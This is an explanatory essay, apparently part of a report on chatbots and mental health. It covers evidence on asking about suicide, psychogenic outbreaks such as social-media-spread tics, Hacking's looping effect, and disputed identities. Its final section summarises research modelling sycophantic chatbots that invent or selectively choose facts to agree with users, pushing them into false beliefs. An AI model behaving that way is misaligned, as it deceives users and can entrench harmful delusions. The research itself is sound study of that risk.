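Many people avoid mentioning suicide to someone they are worried about, for fear of giving them the idea. Professionals share this fear. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey of research ethics committee members in which 65% were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk. If this fear were justified, a chatbot should never raise suicide before the user does.

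The evidence suggests that asking people about suicide does not harm them. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of thirteen articles, found no significant harmful effect from the assessment itself. In a small study of people with bipolar disorder, 17 out of 20 said that talking about suicide had not distressed them. The WHO lists the belief that talking about suicide is dangerous as a myth, and argues that an open conversation can give a person other options or time to reconsider.

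Some people may respond differently from the average, and frequent questions may have different effects from a single question. Some researchers send people short questions on their phones throughout the day. *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress* states that no data so far show harm from this. But some of the particularly high-risk people interviewed for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* reported that the questions had strengthened or even started suicidal thoughts. The thoughts faded within hours, and no one reported that the questions had led to planning or suicidal behaviour. The researchers had told participants to stop if the questions became too much.

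Asking someone directly about suicide is therefore very unlikely to make them suicidal if they are not already, and it may reveal an urgent danger. This is a reason for a chatbot to ask when a user seems to be in despair, but not to ask every few minutes or discuss death with the user late into the night. The studies also concern questions from researchers and clinicians, who can usually arrange help if the answer is yes.

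### Which rules apply to a private conversation

The ban on describing suicide methods applies at least as strongly to a chatbot as to a newspaper. WHO accepts that an editor may decide to mention a method, and asks the editor to do so once and in general terms. That exception exists because the death is news, and a chatbot has no such duty to inform the public.

The rules against romanticising suicide, presenting it as a solution or attributing it to a single cause also apply to chatbots. If a man writes that he wants to die because his wife left him, the loss is real, but a reply that treats it as a sufficient reason would make his conclusion look inevitable. A chatbot can also show that people recover, ideally through ordinary examples, and suggest one or two services available where the user lives.

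Rules about headlines, front pages and the order of a news bulletin have no equivalent in a private chat. Some other media rules would do harm if a developer copied them literally. WHO asks editors to keep the word "suicide" out of most headlines, but a chatbot that avoided the word could not ask users directly whether they are thinking about suicide, which research supports doing. Newspapers should not print suicide notes, but a woman whose father died by suicide may need to talk about the note he left her.

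Guidelines for journalists mostly cover what to leave out, because journalists cannot hear how their readers respond. Someone listening to one person has to decide what to ask next, whether the danger is immediate, and when to say very little. A recovery story may encourage a newspaper reader but sound like a change of subject to someone who has just admitted for the first time that she wants to die. The trials compared recovery stories with articles about vaccination or building works, so they cannot show whether a story or another question would help her more.

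## Outbreaks of illness without a physical cause

Researchers who count suicides after a news story rarely know whether the people who died had seen it. Psychogenic outbreaks, in which symptoms with no physical cause spread through a group, are easier to trace because investigators can ask the people affected what they saw and whom they knew.

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at a high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea and trouble breathing, and several of her students felt ill too. Someone sounded the fire alarm, and much of the school watched ambulances take the teacher and students away. A hundred people went to the local emergency room that day, and 71 more went five days later, after the school had reopened. *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues,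 2000) describes the search for a poison. Investigators took more than 220 air samples, tested blood and urine from about a hundred people, and explored nearby caves, but found nothing that could explain the illness.

The pattern of cases did not suggest a gas either. People fell ill in 36 classrooms, which had several separate ventilation systems, and they used more than 30 different words for the smell. A month later, 284 students filled in a questionnaire. Of those who had seen someone ill, 40% had become ill, compared with 16% of those who had not. Of those who knew that a classmate was ill, 46% had become ill, compared with 13% of the rest. Students who had been ill may have remembered other people's illness better, which would exaggerate these differences. But differences in memory would not explain why students' location in the building before the alarm made no difference to whether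 they fell ill.

The location of patients can also suggest a physical cause. After a stench at a Korean high school near an industrial complex, 105 people sought medical care over five days. In *An outbreak of neurologic symptoms among patients exposed to an unknown stench*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2022) found a cluster of patients on the south side. A drifting gas could produce such a cluster, so the pattern is a reason to keep looking for a gas.

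*Mass Psychogenic Illness* (Jones, 2000) lists the usual marks of a psychogenic outbreak. The symptoms fit no single physical cause, and tests find little. The symptoms spread quickly among people who see or hear of someone ill, and fade quickly once people leave the place where the outbreak began. The group is often under stress, and women, teenagers and children are affected more than others. Each mark has exceptions, so doctors have to judge the whole pattern.

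The first person to fall ill may also have a different illness from everyone else. In McMinnville, some floor drains in the teacher's classroom had dried out and no longer blocked gas from the pipes. The gas could have made the first few people feel sick, though no test showed that it did, and fear could have affected the rest.

### Le Roy, New York

In 2011 and 2012, nineteen young people at the high school in Le Roy, New York, suddenly developed twitches and vocal outbursts. Doctors diagnosed conversion disorder, in which stress is thought to produce neurological symptoms without a neurological disease. Some parents did not believe the diagnosis. Good Morning America reported that they wanted the environmental activist Erin Brockovich to investigate the school, and that she suspected chemicals from a 1970 train derailment about three miles away. Two environmental studies found no contaminant,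 according to Live Science's *Mass Hysteria Confirmed in New York School*.

*The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, a review, describes how affected students in Le Roy posted videos of their symptoms on YouTube and Facebook. David Lichter, a neurologist who examined one of the students, suggested that such sites might have contributed to the outbreak (WBFO, *UB neurology professor discusses Tourette-like symptoms in Le Roy School District*, 2012). This was hard to test because the students could also see each other at school.

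### The tic-like behaviours of 2020–22

Tics are sudden, involuntary movements or sounds. In Tourette syndrome they begin in childhood and continue for years. From 2019, and in much greater numbers from 2020, clinics saw young people whose tics had begun abruptly in their teens or later. Doctors call these "functional tic-like behaviours". "Functional" means that no damage or disease in the nervous system explains the symptoms, and the term does not imply that the patient is pretending.

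In February 2019, Jan Zimmermann, a 22-year-old in Germany who says he has Tourette syndrome, started a YouTube channel called *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain"), which gained a million subscribers in about three months. That May, a clinic in Hannover saw the first of a series of patients with very similar symptoms. *Stop that! It's not Tourette's* (Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues) reports that patients shouted the same phrases as Zimmermann, including the German for "flying sharks", and crushed eggs in the kitchen as he did. Zimmermann calls his condition "Gisela", and more than half of the 32 patients in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) had also given theirs an old-fashioned German name, such as Günter or Helga. Müller-Vahl and colleagues called this the first psychogenic outbreak to spread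 solely through social media.

Specialists distinguish these behaviours from Tourette syndrome by several features:

| | Tourette syndrome | Functional tic-like behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Gradual, in childhood | Usually abrupt, in the teens or later |
| Part of the body | Mostly eyes and face at first | Mostly arms and trunk |
| Typical symptoms | Blinking, throat clearing | Whole phrases, gestures, throwing things |
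| Swearing and insults | In a minority of patients, usually a few single words | Common and very varied |
| Course | Comes and goes | Often worsens steadily at first |
| When other people are present | Usually fewer tics | Often more |
| Sex | Mostly boys | Mostly girls and young women, but not in the German cases |

No single feature is enough to make the diagnosis. Müller-Vahl and colleagues thought their patients described the urge before a tic differently from people with Tourette syndrome, but a later comparison in Calgary, Canada, found no significant difference in these urges. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) includes that comparison among its 39 studies.

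At one Boston hospital, new cases of functional tic-like behaviours rose from 2 before the pandemic to 17 after it began. At a Sydney clinic, the share of tic patients with these behaviours rose from 2% in 2018 to 36% in 2021. A Calgary clinic had recorded 20 young patients with these behaviours by 2021, and later followed 83.

*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics* (Jack, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used family doctors' records of 3.9 million people aged 4 to 18 in England. Among girls aged 12 to 18, the rate of first recorded tics was 2.5 per 10,000 a year in 2015–2019, 10.3 in 2020 and 13.1 in 2021. Among boys of the same age, it rose only from 4.6 to 6.2. The monthly rate for girls peaked in March 2021, near the end of England's third lockdown, and then declined.

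### Which explanation fits

Most of the rise in cases was probably real. Specialist clinics might have seen more cases because doctors referred more patients, but the number of Boston patients with ordinary tics hardly changed (114 before and 112 after), which counts against this explanation. The English records are stronger evidence, since most families see a family doctor before any specialist. Publicity about girls with tics could still have prompted some families to make appointments. However, the English rate had already risen about eightfold by autumn 2020, and the medical papers that drew attention to these cases date from 2021 onwards.

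Pandemic distress could explain the timing of symptoms in England but not in Germany, where at least 19 of the 32 patients developed symptoms before the country's first COVID-19 case. Distress also cannot explain the specific content of the symptoms, such as a teenager shouting about flying sharks.

Earlier illness helps to explain who was affected. Of the German patients, 15 also had Tourette syndrome and 30 had other psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, depression or difficulty making friends. In a Danish study that Gary and colleagues summarise, 79% of patients with functional tics had experienced a psychological or social trigger around the time their tics began, compared with 14% of patients with Tourette syndrome. But many teenagers were anxious before 2019, so anxiety alone cannot explain a sudden wave of tics.

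The copied phrases are good evidence that the videos shaped the symptoms, and the sex of the patients supports this. Half of those in Hannover were male, while about nine in ten in Calgary were female, and the most influential figure there was a young woman on TikTok. It is harder to show that the videos made people ill who would otherwise have been well. All 32 German patients had watched the channel, but the clinic selected them for exposure to such videos, so this does not show that the videos were the cause. Only about half of 105 patients in Birmingham, England, reported seeing tic-related content. In a cluster of eight girls at a Minnesota school, three had seen it, and investigators concluded that the girls had probably picked up the behaviour from each other.

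A Calgary study also found no significant difference in exposure to tic videos between patients with functional tics, patients with Tourette syndrome and people with neither. The videos could still have contributed to the illness, because exposure would be similar across the groups if most teenagers had seen them. But the result shows that watching them does not by itself explain why one person became ill and another did not.

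The most likely explanation is that distress and earlier illness made some young people vulnerable, and a video or a classmate influenced which symptoms they developed. An international registry of 294 patients supports this explanation because it suggests two types of case, one linked to social media and one not. The early German cases are the best evidence that videos did more than shape the symptoms of existing distress, because functional tics had been rare and these cases appeared within months of the channel's launch. Even so, some of these patients might have developed different symptoms without the videos.

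### Recovery and what helped

Most patients improved. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of the 53 patients from Hannover about two years after their first assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved, four had not changed and none was worse. In a London follow-up of 43 adolescents, about 65% had improved or recovered, but around a fifth were worse, and three-quarters had other functional symptoms, up from 60% at first. *Time is ticking for TikTok tics*, which followed 56 adolescents in Boston, also found that some lost their tics but kept other psychosomatic problems. If the tics were only the form their distress had taken, the distress could continue after the tics stopped.

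A clear diagnosis seems to help some patients. Four of the 32 patients in Hannover improved markedly as soon as they received one, and patients improved more if they had reached the clinic sooner after their symptoms began. Müller-Vahl and colleagues write that speculation and heavy media coverage made the Le Roy outbreak worse, and that symptoms there also declined rapidly once the diagnosis was established.

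Doctors also advise families and schools to pay less attention to the tics. Many of the German patients had gained something from their symptoms, such as permission to leave class or more affection at home. Those who had since lost these benefits estimated their improvement at 80% on average, compared with 46% among those who still had them. This is weak evidence that losing the benefits helped, because the overall comparison between groups was not statistically significant. Patients may also have lost the benefits because they improved, as when a school stops making allowances for a pupil who has recovered.

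The evidence that watching fewer videos helps is even weaker. Patients who cut their time on social media did not improve significantly more than other patients, though nobody asked whether they had stopped watching videos of tics. Hartung and colleagues suggest that the videos may trigger symptoms without keeping them going.

Treating the underlying distress makes sense, since patients with depression improved less. *Prognosis of rapid onset functional tic-like behaviors* (Howlett, Martino and colleagues, 2022) found that adolescents in Calgary had improved significantly after six months. Many such patients receive treatment for anxiety or depression. But the Boston patients improved at similar rates whatever treatment they had, and therapy made no significant difference in Hannover. Gary and colleagues found only two studies designed to test a treatment, and neither had a comparison group.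 Many patients may simply have recovered with time.

### The danger of a wrong diagnosis

Calling an illness psychogenic can stop doctors from looking for another cause. In Le Roy, three of the first 12 students had earlier conditions, one of them Tourette syndrome (Owens, *Three of the original 12 students with tic-like symptoms in Le Roy*). Jones warns that any large group may include someone with an unrelated physical disease, and recommends carefully examining anyone whose symptoms are severe, persistent or unusual.

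*A Call for Caution* (Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues, 2022) argues that Müller-Vahl and colleagues drew too sharp a line between functional tics and Tourette syndrome. Doctors have a long history of dismissing women's neurological illnesses as hysteria, and girls with Tourette syndrome tend to develop later and more complex tics than boys, so a doctor could easily mistake their tics for functional ones. The paper also objects to diagnosing people from their videos, and reports that people with tics were accused of faking after Müller-Vahl and colleagues published their paper.

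Mistaking a functional illness for a physical one also does harm. Before coming to the Hannover clinic, 30 of the 32 patients had been misdiagnosed with tics or Tourette syndrome, and 20 had taken drugs for it. Another group from the same clinic had both Tourette syndrome and functional tics. About one in ten of them had undergone deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, before anyone recognised the functional tics.

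In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, Wessely thought that a firm public statement of a correct diagnosis would probably limit the spread of symptoms but might alienate the people who already had them. Jones advises doctors to tell patients that their symptoms are real, even though no poison caused them. Doctors can do this without endorsing a false belief about the cause.

### A model to copy and an audience

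In these outbreaks, people usually saw or heard of someone with the symptoms before developing them, and others then noticed their symptoms. Someone in a private text conversation with a chatbot sees nobody with symptoms and has no classmates watching, so a chatbot is unlikely to spread tics as a video can. It could still spread phrases, which the German patients copied along with movements. If a chatbot told many users that they were prophets, they might repeat its wording much as the patients repeated Zimmermann's.

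A chatbot can also give a user attention at any hour, though it cannot excuse her from an exam or make her popular at school. Her belief would spread to other people only if she told them about it or posted her chats, much as 11 of the 32 German patients had shown their tics on social media.

Doctors can often end a school outbreak by separating the people affected and sending them home. That would do little for someone whose symptoms or beliefs came from a chatbot, because they could keep talking to it at home.

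## Clinical histories and surveys of rare identities

Researchers could compare the start of the German patients' tics with the launch of the YouTube channel. But for a rare identity, they usually have only the person's own account, given decades after the identity began. That makes it hard to tell whether the person took the idea from someone else or had it all along.

### The looping effect and semantic contagion

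The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifying people changes them. Doctors describe a kind of patient, and patients who hear the description begin to see themselves and act differently. The description then fits them less well, so doctors revise it, and the revision changes patients again. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, called this the **looping effect**.

His main example was multiple personality, in which a person seems to have several personalities that take turns controlling what she does. A few psychiatrists began diagnosing it around 1970. Their first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Doctors had come to expect such numbers, and therapists were encouraging patients to find more.

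Hacking (1995), in *Rewriting the Soul*, used the term **semantic contagion** for the part that a new name plays. A woman who lost hours of her day and learned that she had said cruel things she couldn't remember might have called herself forgetful or nervous in 1955. In 1985 she could have said that another personality had taken over, and decided that an afternoon she couldn't remember from when she was nine was that personality's first appearance. The name would have given her a new way to understand herself, whether or not anything else about her had changed.

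Hacking did not think names do this alone. Multiple personality also had clinics, experts who taught weekend courses, talk shows that put patients on television, and a theory of its cause that almost everyone had heard. He describes a sceptical doctor in Ontario who would ask such a patient for her health insurance card and say that the one person named and pictured on it was the only person in treatment. Hacking expected a patient convinced by this doctor to become a very different person from one treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

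In *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Hacking distinguished the claim that nobody had multiple personalities in 1955 from the claim that nobody then thought of themselves as a "multiple", or dealt with their family and employer as one. He believed both. But he thought it absurd to say that in 1950 there were no autistic adults of the kind later called "high-functioning". There probably were a few, but they had no such way to understand themselves. So a new identity can appear because people have changed, or because people who were already that way have acquired a name for it.

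Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts multiple personality as a real looping effect but argues that such cases are much rarer than Hacking suggested. A diagnosis of depression changes how a person sees herself and behaves, but it causes a looping effect only if it changes many people in the same way, and so much that doctors have to revise what "depression" means. Tsou thinks that a condition with a stable biological basis can keep its definition however patients react to the diagnosis.

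### The wish for an amputation

The psychiatrist Michael First interviewed 52 people by telephone for *Desire for amputation of a limb* (2005). Their average age was 48.6, and 47 were men. Nine of them (17%) had already had an arm or leg amputated, and most of them had risked their lives to do it. None of the 52 was delusional. The reason they gave most often for wanting an amputation was that their body did not match their true self. All but one said the wish had begun in childhood or early adolescence.

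If their memories are accurate, the internet did not cause their wish. The average participant was a child in the 1960s. Even the youngest, who was 23, turned 12 no later than about 1993, when few families were online. *Body integrity identity disorder* (Barrow and Oyebode, 2018) summarises a later survey of 54 people, in which the average age at onset was six or seven. Since the late 1800s, doctors have described people who wished to be disabled, according to Scientific American's *Amputee Envy*.

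Something else in childhood could still have prompted the wish. About a fifth of First's participants traced the wish to a disability such as a limp or a broken leg, and Barrow and Oyebode list early contact with an amputee as a common feature. But most children who break a leg or see an amputee never develop such a wish, and a child who already had it would be more likely to remember seeing an amputee.

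The memories are less reliable than they look. Most participants were describing events from several decades earlier, after years of thinking about them. If Hacking is right, a new name changes how people understand their past, so memories collected after someone has adopted the name are the kind that semantic contagion would distort. Many children play at limping, and an adult who has since read about the condition may remember the game as its first sign.

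The choice of participants is also a problem. About two-thirds of First's participants came through the internet and the rest through other participants. One man referred eight others, so nine of the 52 came from a single circle of acquaintances. People in the same groups may learn to tell their histories in the same way, and some have a reason to report an early start. In MEL Magazine's *The People Who Dream of Being Amputees*, a man who assesses others with the wish treats a start after puberty as a red flag. Someone whose wish began at 30, after reading about it, might keep quiet about that or never volunteer for a study.

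Brain research offers evidence that does not depend on memory. Several researchers suspect that the right superior parietal lobule, an area thought to combine sensations into an image of the body, is involved in the desire to lose a limb. In an experiment that MEL Magazine describes, the neuroscientist Paul McGeoch tapped four people's legs while recording their brain activity. In the three who wanted to lose one leg, the right parietal lobe responded to taps on the other leg but not on the unwanted one. The fourth wanted to lose both legs, and tapping either one produced no response. Barrow and Oyebode cite another study that found a thinner cortex in this area. However, a third study found unusually strong responses to touch across a wider network, whether or not the limb felt foreign.

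These studies are small, and scans of adults cannot show when a difference arose, because decades of attention to a limb, or of pretending to have lost it, might change how the brain responds to touch. The scans do make it less likely that the wish is a passing idea from a website.

About 65% of First's participants had been in psychotherapy, and almost half of those had never told their therapist about the wish. When people who have hidden the wish join a forum, the number of visible cases rises even though nobody has newly acquired it. The forums could still strengthen the wish or make acting on it seem normal, and some members exchange dangerous advice. No study has measured these effects. Nobody has counted cases over time either, and estimates range from a few hundred to several thousand people worldwide. Online descriptions have produced no obvious epidemic in the more than two decades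 since Elliott asked whether describing the condition could spread it.

### Multiple personality

By one count, doctors had recorded ten cases of multiple personality in the fifty years before 1972. By 1986 the estimated number of diagnoses was six thousand. *Sybil*, a bestselling book about one patient's treatment, came out in 1973, and a television film of it followed in 1976.

Many clinicians explain multiple personality by trauma, believing that severe abuse in early childhood can prevent a single sense of self from forming and that the child keeps unbearable memories apart. On this view, such patients had always existed, but earlier doctors missed them or called them schizophrenic, partly because few doctors asked about sexual abuse. Critics blame suggestion. They argue that therapists, often using hypnosis, asked to speak to other personalities, and that unhappy and suggestible patients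 produced them, sometimes with false memories of abuse. The sociologist Sherry Turkle raised another possibility in "Laying Out the Moods", her review of Hacking's book in the *London Review of Books*, which was that multiple personality was a new symptom of an old illness. That would be shaping of an existing illness, whereas the critics' account includes induction.

A 2012 review by Constance Dalenberg and colleagues found a moderate association between trauma and dissociation (a loss of the usual connection between thoughts, memories and sense of self), including in studies with independent evidence that the trauma had happened. But dissociation is much broader than having several personalities, so this link does not explain why dissociation took that form after 1970.

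The critics can point to how unevenly the diagnoses were distributed. In 1992, the psychiatrist Jiri Modestin reported a survey of psychiatrists in Switzerland. About 90% had never seen a patient with multiple personality, while three had each seen more than twenty. Those three may have been creating cases, but doctors also refer unusual patients to the few colleagues who specialise in them.

The rise in the number of personalities per patient is stronger evidence, because better recognition would lead doctors to find more patients but would not obviously take the average patient from two or three personalities to 17. Therapists who search for longer may find more, though that is close to what the critics allege. After the American Psychiatric Association renamed the condition "dissociative identity disorder" in 1994, doctors stopped expecting a long list of separate personalities, and Hacking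 reports that patients stopped arriving with such lists. The most likely explanation is that many patients were already in serious distress, often after real abuse, and that therapists and television shaped the form it took. Some patients may have had no such experience before therapy, but few had earlier records that could settle this.

The dispute has returned on TikTok, where young people post videos of their "systems" of several selves, often after diagnosing themselves. In a 2022 article, the child psychiatrist Andrea Giedinghagen compared these videos with the tic-like behaviours and proposed that some viewers were copying symptoms and others were feigning illness for attention. Sceptics also note that patients usually hide the condition. The 2011 treatment guidelines from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation cite an estimate that only 6% display it openly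 most of the time.

This does not show that people in the videos are mistaken. People who post such videos choose to be seen, so the videos would overrepresent the minority who are open about the condition. If 1% of American adults had the condition, as some surveys suggest, 6% of them would still be more than 150,000 people. People also diagnose themselves because assessments are slow and expensive, and because having a name for their experience can bring recognition and reduce shame. The risk is that someone with a different, treatable problem adopts the wrong diagnosis and stops looking for the right one.

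In the master's thesis *Limitations of the ecological niche*, Hoepman objects that Hacking gave institutions sole power to make such names legitimate, when people can now find them online. Hacking did leave some room for this when he wrote that people whom doctors classify often try to take back control, sometimes by creating their own experts. But he still expected a movement to be involved, and a chatbot could suggest a name to someone who doesn't belong to one.

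Some people live as several selves without distress. They often call themselves "plural", and many describe their selves as cooperating and want no treatment. The American diagnostic manual requires distress or impairment for a diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder, so these people do not have it. Researchers who survey plural people therefore need to ask about the identity and about distress separately. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with multiple personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people do, but five years later he visited a bar for people with multiple personalities. Hobbyists known as tulpamancers follow online guides and practise for months until they experience an imagined companion as a separate mind. Their reports are the clearest sign that written instructions can help produce such an experience, at least in people who want it and work at it.

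### Anorexia in Hong Kong

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychiatrist Sing Lee treated people in Hong Kong who were dangerously underweight but often had no fear of being fat, which Western textbooks described as central to anorexia. Many said instead that they had no appetite or felt bloated. Of the 70 patients Lee and his colleagues described in 1993, 41 did not fear being fat.

In 1994 a schoolgirl with anorexia collapsed and died on a Hong Kong street, and newspapers explained her death using Western accounts of dieting and fear of fatness. Lee and colleagues later reviewed patients seen at one clinic over two decades. About twice as many patients came between 1998 and 2007 as in the previous decade, and fear of fatness had become more common among those with anorexia.

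The illness existed before the publicity, so the change in what patients feared is a good example of shaping. The newspapers may have caused that change, but so may Western fashion and dieting, which were spreading in Hong Kong at the same time. The doubling of patients is harder to interpret, because more people may have fallen ill, or more families may have recognised the illness and known where to take a daughter who had it.

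### The dispute over "rapid-onset" gender dysphoria

Being transgender is not a delusion. A transgender man is not mistaken about what body he has or what sex his birth certificate recorded. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, lists gender incongruence (a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex) among conditions related to sexual health, not as a mental disorder. The dispute is about why many more teenagers, especially those registered female at birth, have come to gender clinics since about 2010.

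In 2018 the physician Lisa Littman published a survey of 256 parents in the journal *PLOS ONE*. All of them believed their child's gender dysphoria, or distress about a mismatch between gender identity and sex, had begun suddenly during or after puberty. About 87% reported that the child had started spending more time online, had a friend who came out as transgender around the same time, or both. Littman called this pattern "rapid-onset gender dysphoria" and suggested that friends and social media might be spreading it.

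Littman had surveyed parents, not the teenagers, and had advertised for them on three websites whose readers tended to doubt that their children were transgender. After complaints, the journal reviewed the paper and published a correction in 2019. The results barely changed, but the new title and text made clear that the results described parents' perceptions, that "rapid-onset gender dysphoria" was not a diagnosis, and that the survey could suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Littman replied to one critic, Arjee Restar, that other studies of transgender children also rely on parents and recruit them through sympathetic groups.

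That reply is fair but limited, because a parent can date only what she noticed. Jack Turban and colleagues (2023) analysed a survey of more than 27,000 transgender adults in the United States. Those who had realised they were transgender by the age of ten had typically waited 14 years before telling anyone. A parent who found out only then could easily think the change was sudden. The survey relies on adults' memories of childhood, so it has the same weakness as First's interviews. But about 41% of those surveyed dated their realisation to the age of 11 or later, so a start in adolescence is not unusual and need not imply that anyone else caused it.

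Clinic-based studies have not supported Littman's hypothesis. Greta Bauer, Margaret Lawson and Daniel Metzger (2022) studied 173 teenagers at ten Canadian gender clinics. If friends and distress were producing a new kind of case, teenagers who had recently recognised their gender should have had more mental health problems and more support from online or transgender friends. Bauer and colleagues found no such pattern. Littman objected that they had not studied rapid onset. It is true that a recent realisation need not be sudden. At the Amsterdam clinic, Arnoldussen and colleagues (2020) compared 1,072 teenagers referred between 2000 and 2016. Later patients did not have more psychological difficulties or milder dysphoria than earlier ones, although a larger share were registered female at birth. The researchers concluded that seeking help had probably become more common.

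In her 2024 review for the English health service, Hilary Cass thought the rise was too fast for greater acceptance alone to explain, and that acceptance did not explain the change in the sex ratio. That is a reason to look for additional causes, but not evidence that teenagers acquire the identity from friends. Friends and websites may well influence when teenagers come out and which words they use, but no study has shown that this influence produces a distinct, rapid-onset condition.

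### Spread or disclosure

In all these cases, more people reporting an identity could mean that it had spread, that fewer people were hiding it, that people had a new name for an old experience, or that doctors had widened a diagnosis. Disclosure alone can have a large effect. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 people have some identity, and that the share of them who disclose it rises from a tenth to a half. The reported rate rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 per 10,000, even though the identity is no more common than before.

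| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Spread | More people have the experience itself, even in anonymous surveys. New cases follow contact with a person or source, in people who earlier reported nothing similar |
| Less concealment | Anonymous surveys show little change, while open reports rise. Older people also come forward and describe long secrecy |
| A new name | The same number of people report the experience when a survey describes it without the name, but more of them use the name |
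| Wider diagnosis | The rise shrinks or disappears when doctors apply the same criteria to old and new records |

In Hacking's example, an early count in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while American surveys reported 57 per 10,000 in 2006. He noted that people disagreed about whether autism had become more common or whether doctors had expanded its definition and become more alert to it. The two totals cannot settle that question, but applying one definition to both groups of children would help.

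Several explanations can be true at once. Naming an experience can reduce shame, so that people who had hidden it come forward, and their stories can then influence others who never had it. Anonymous surveys have limits, because people may hide a wish even from themselves or understand a question differently once the name is well known.

Groups of friends are especially easy to misread. If three friends adopt the same identity in one year, one may have influenced the others, or they may have become friends because they already had similar feelings. To tell which happened, researchers would need to question a large group of children every year, starting before most of them had heard the identity's name, and record both their friendships and their feelings. Asking the friends afterwards would again rely on their memories.

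First's interviews, Littman's survey and most histories of multiple personality include no record from before the person encountered the idea. A chat log can provide part of that record, but it cannot show what the user had read elsewhere or had felt for years but never typed.

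## Mathematical models of agreement, and experiments on people

Experimenters can ask participants what they believe before randomly assigning them to different chatbots, so they do not have to rely on people's memories. A mathematical model gives even more control, because its designers decide what the user believes and how she responds to each message. But the user in a model is not a real person, and the people in experiments are mostly volunteers discussing everyday matters.

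### A rational user and an agreeable bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether an agreeable chatbot could mislead a perfectly rational user. Their user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, but she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

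1. The user voices a view. She voices each view as often as she believes it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The bot looks up two facts, such as two of the day's headlines. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks one fact to mention.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a belief by how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

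A headline that makes vaccines look dangerous is 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. A reassuring headline divides them by 1.5. A user who starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous would become 60%, 69% and then 77% confident after three alarming headlines in a row. Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic delusional spiral" when she becomes 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. She reaches those odds, 99 to 1, once she has received 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones.

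The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. In a sycophantic reply, the bot sends whatever message most supports the view the user has just expressed, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it is impartial, choosing one of the two facts at random and reporting it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They also tried a bot that selected facts to support the user's view but never invented them, and a user who suspected that the bot might be sycophantic.

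| Bot | User who trusts the bot | User who suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial (π = 0) | Spirals are very rare | Spirals are very rare |
| Sycophantic, may invent facts | More spirals even at π = 0.1, rising to half of all conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer, but more than with the impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | Fewer than with invented facts, but still more even at π = 0.1 | Fewer again, but more than with the impartial bot from π = 0.2 upwards |

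An impartial bot can mislead a user only if, by chance, many more of its messages point the wrong way than the right way. Two in five of its messages point the wrong way, and the chance that these ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A sycophantic bot makes such an imbalance more likely because its replies depend on what the user has just said. As she becomes more convinced of the false view, she voices it more often and receives more support for it. To test whether this feedback mattered, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented facts at random. It misled trusting users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero.

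Even the truthful bot can mislead a user without making anything up. Suppose that all its replies are sycophantic. When the user voices the false view, the bot can support it unless both facts it can choose from point to the truth, so she receives a misleading fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot. When she voices the true view, she receives a misleading fact 16% of the time. If she is 50% confident in the falsehood, the average is 40%, the same as with the impartial bot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the facts she receives support it.

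Suspicion gives the user only limited protection. The suspicious user starts without knowing π and estimates it from the bot's replies. She soon learns to distrust a bot that nearly always agrees, so spirals become less common when π is 0.6 or more and the bot can invent facts. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to detect. Selected true facts are also harder to detect than invented ones, and the truthful bot was more dangerous for this user than the bot that could invent facts.

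Real users may be less perceptive. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and most did not notice the difference. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because the participant had not asked open-ended questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

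Chandra and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that π is 50% to 70% for leading models, but that range probably overstates how often chatbots confirm falsehoods. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that 58% of cases in the same measurements were classed as sycophantic, but that the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15% of cases.

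### What the user must already suspect

Few people start out 50% sure that they are a prophet. If Ruth, the imaginary bookkeeper, had put the chance at one in a thousand in January, she would need 29 more confirming messages than contrary ones to reach 99%, instead of the 12 she would need if she started at 50%.

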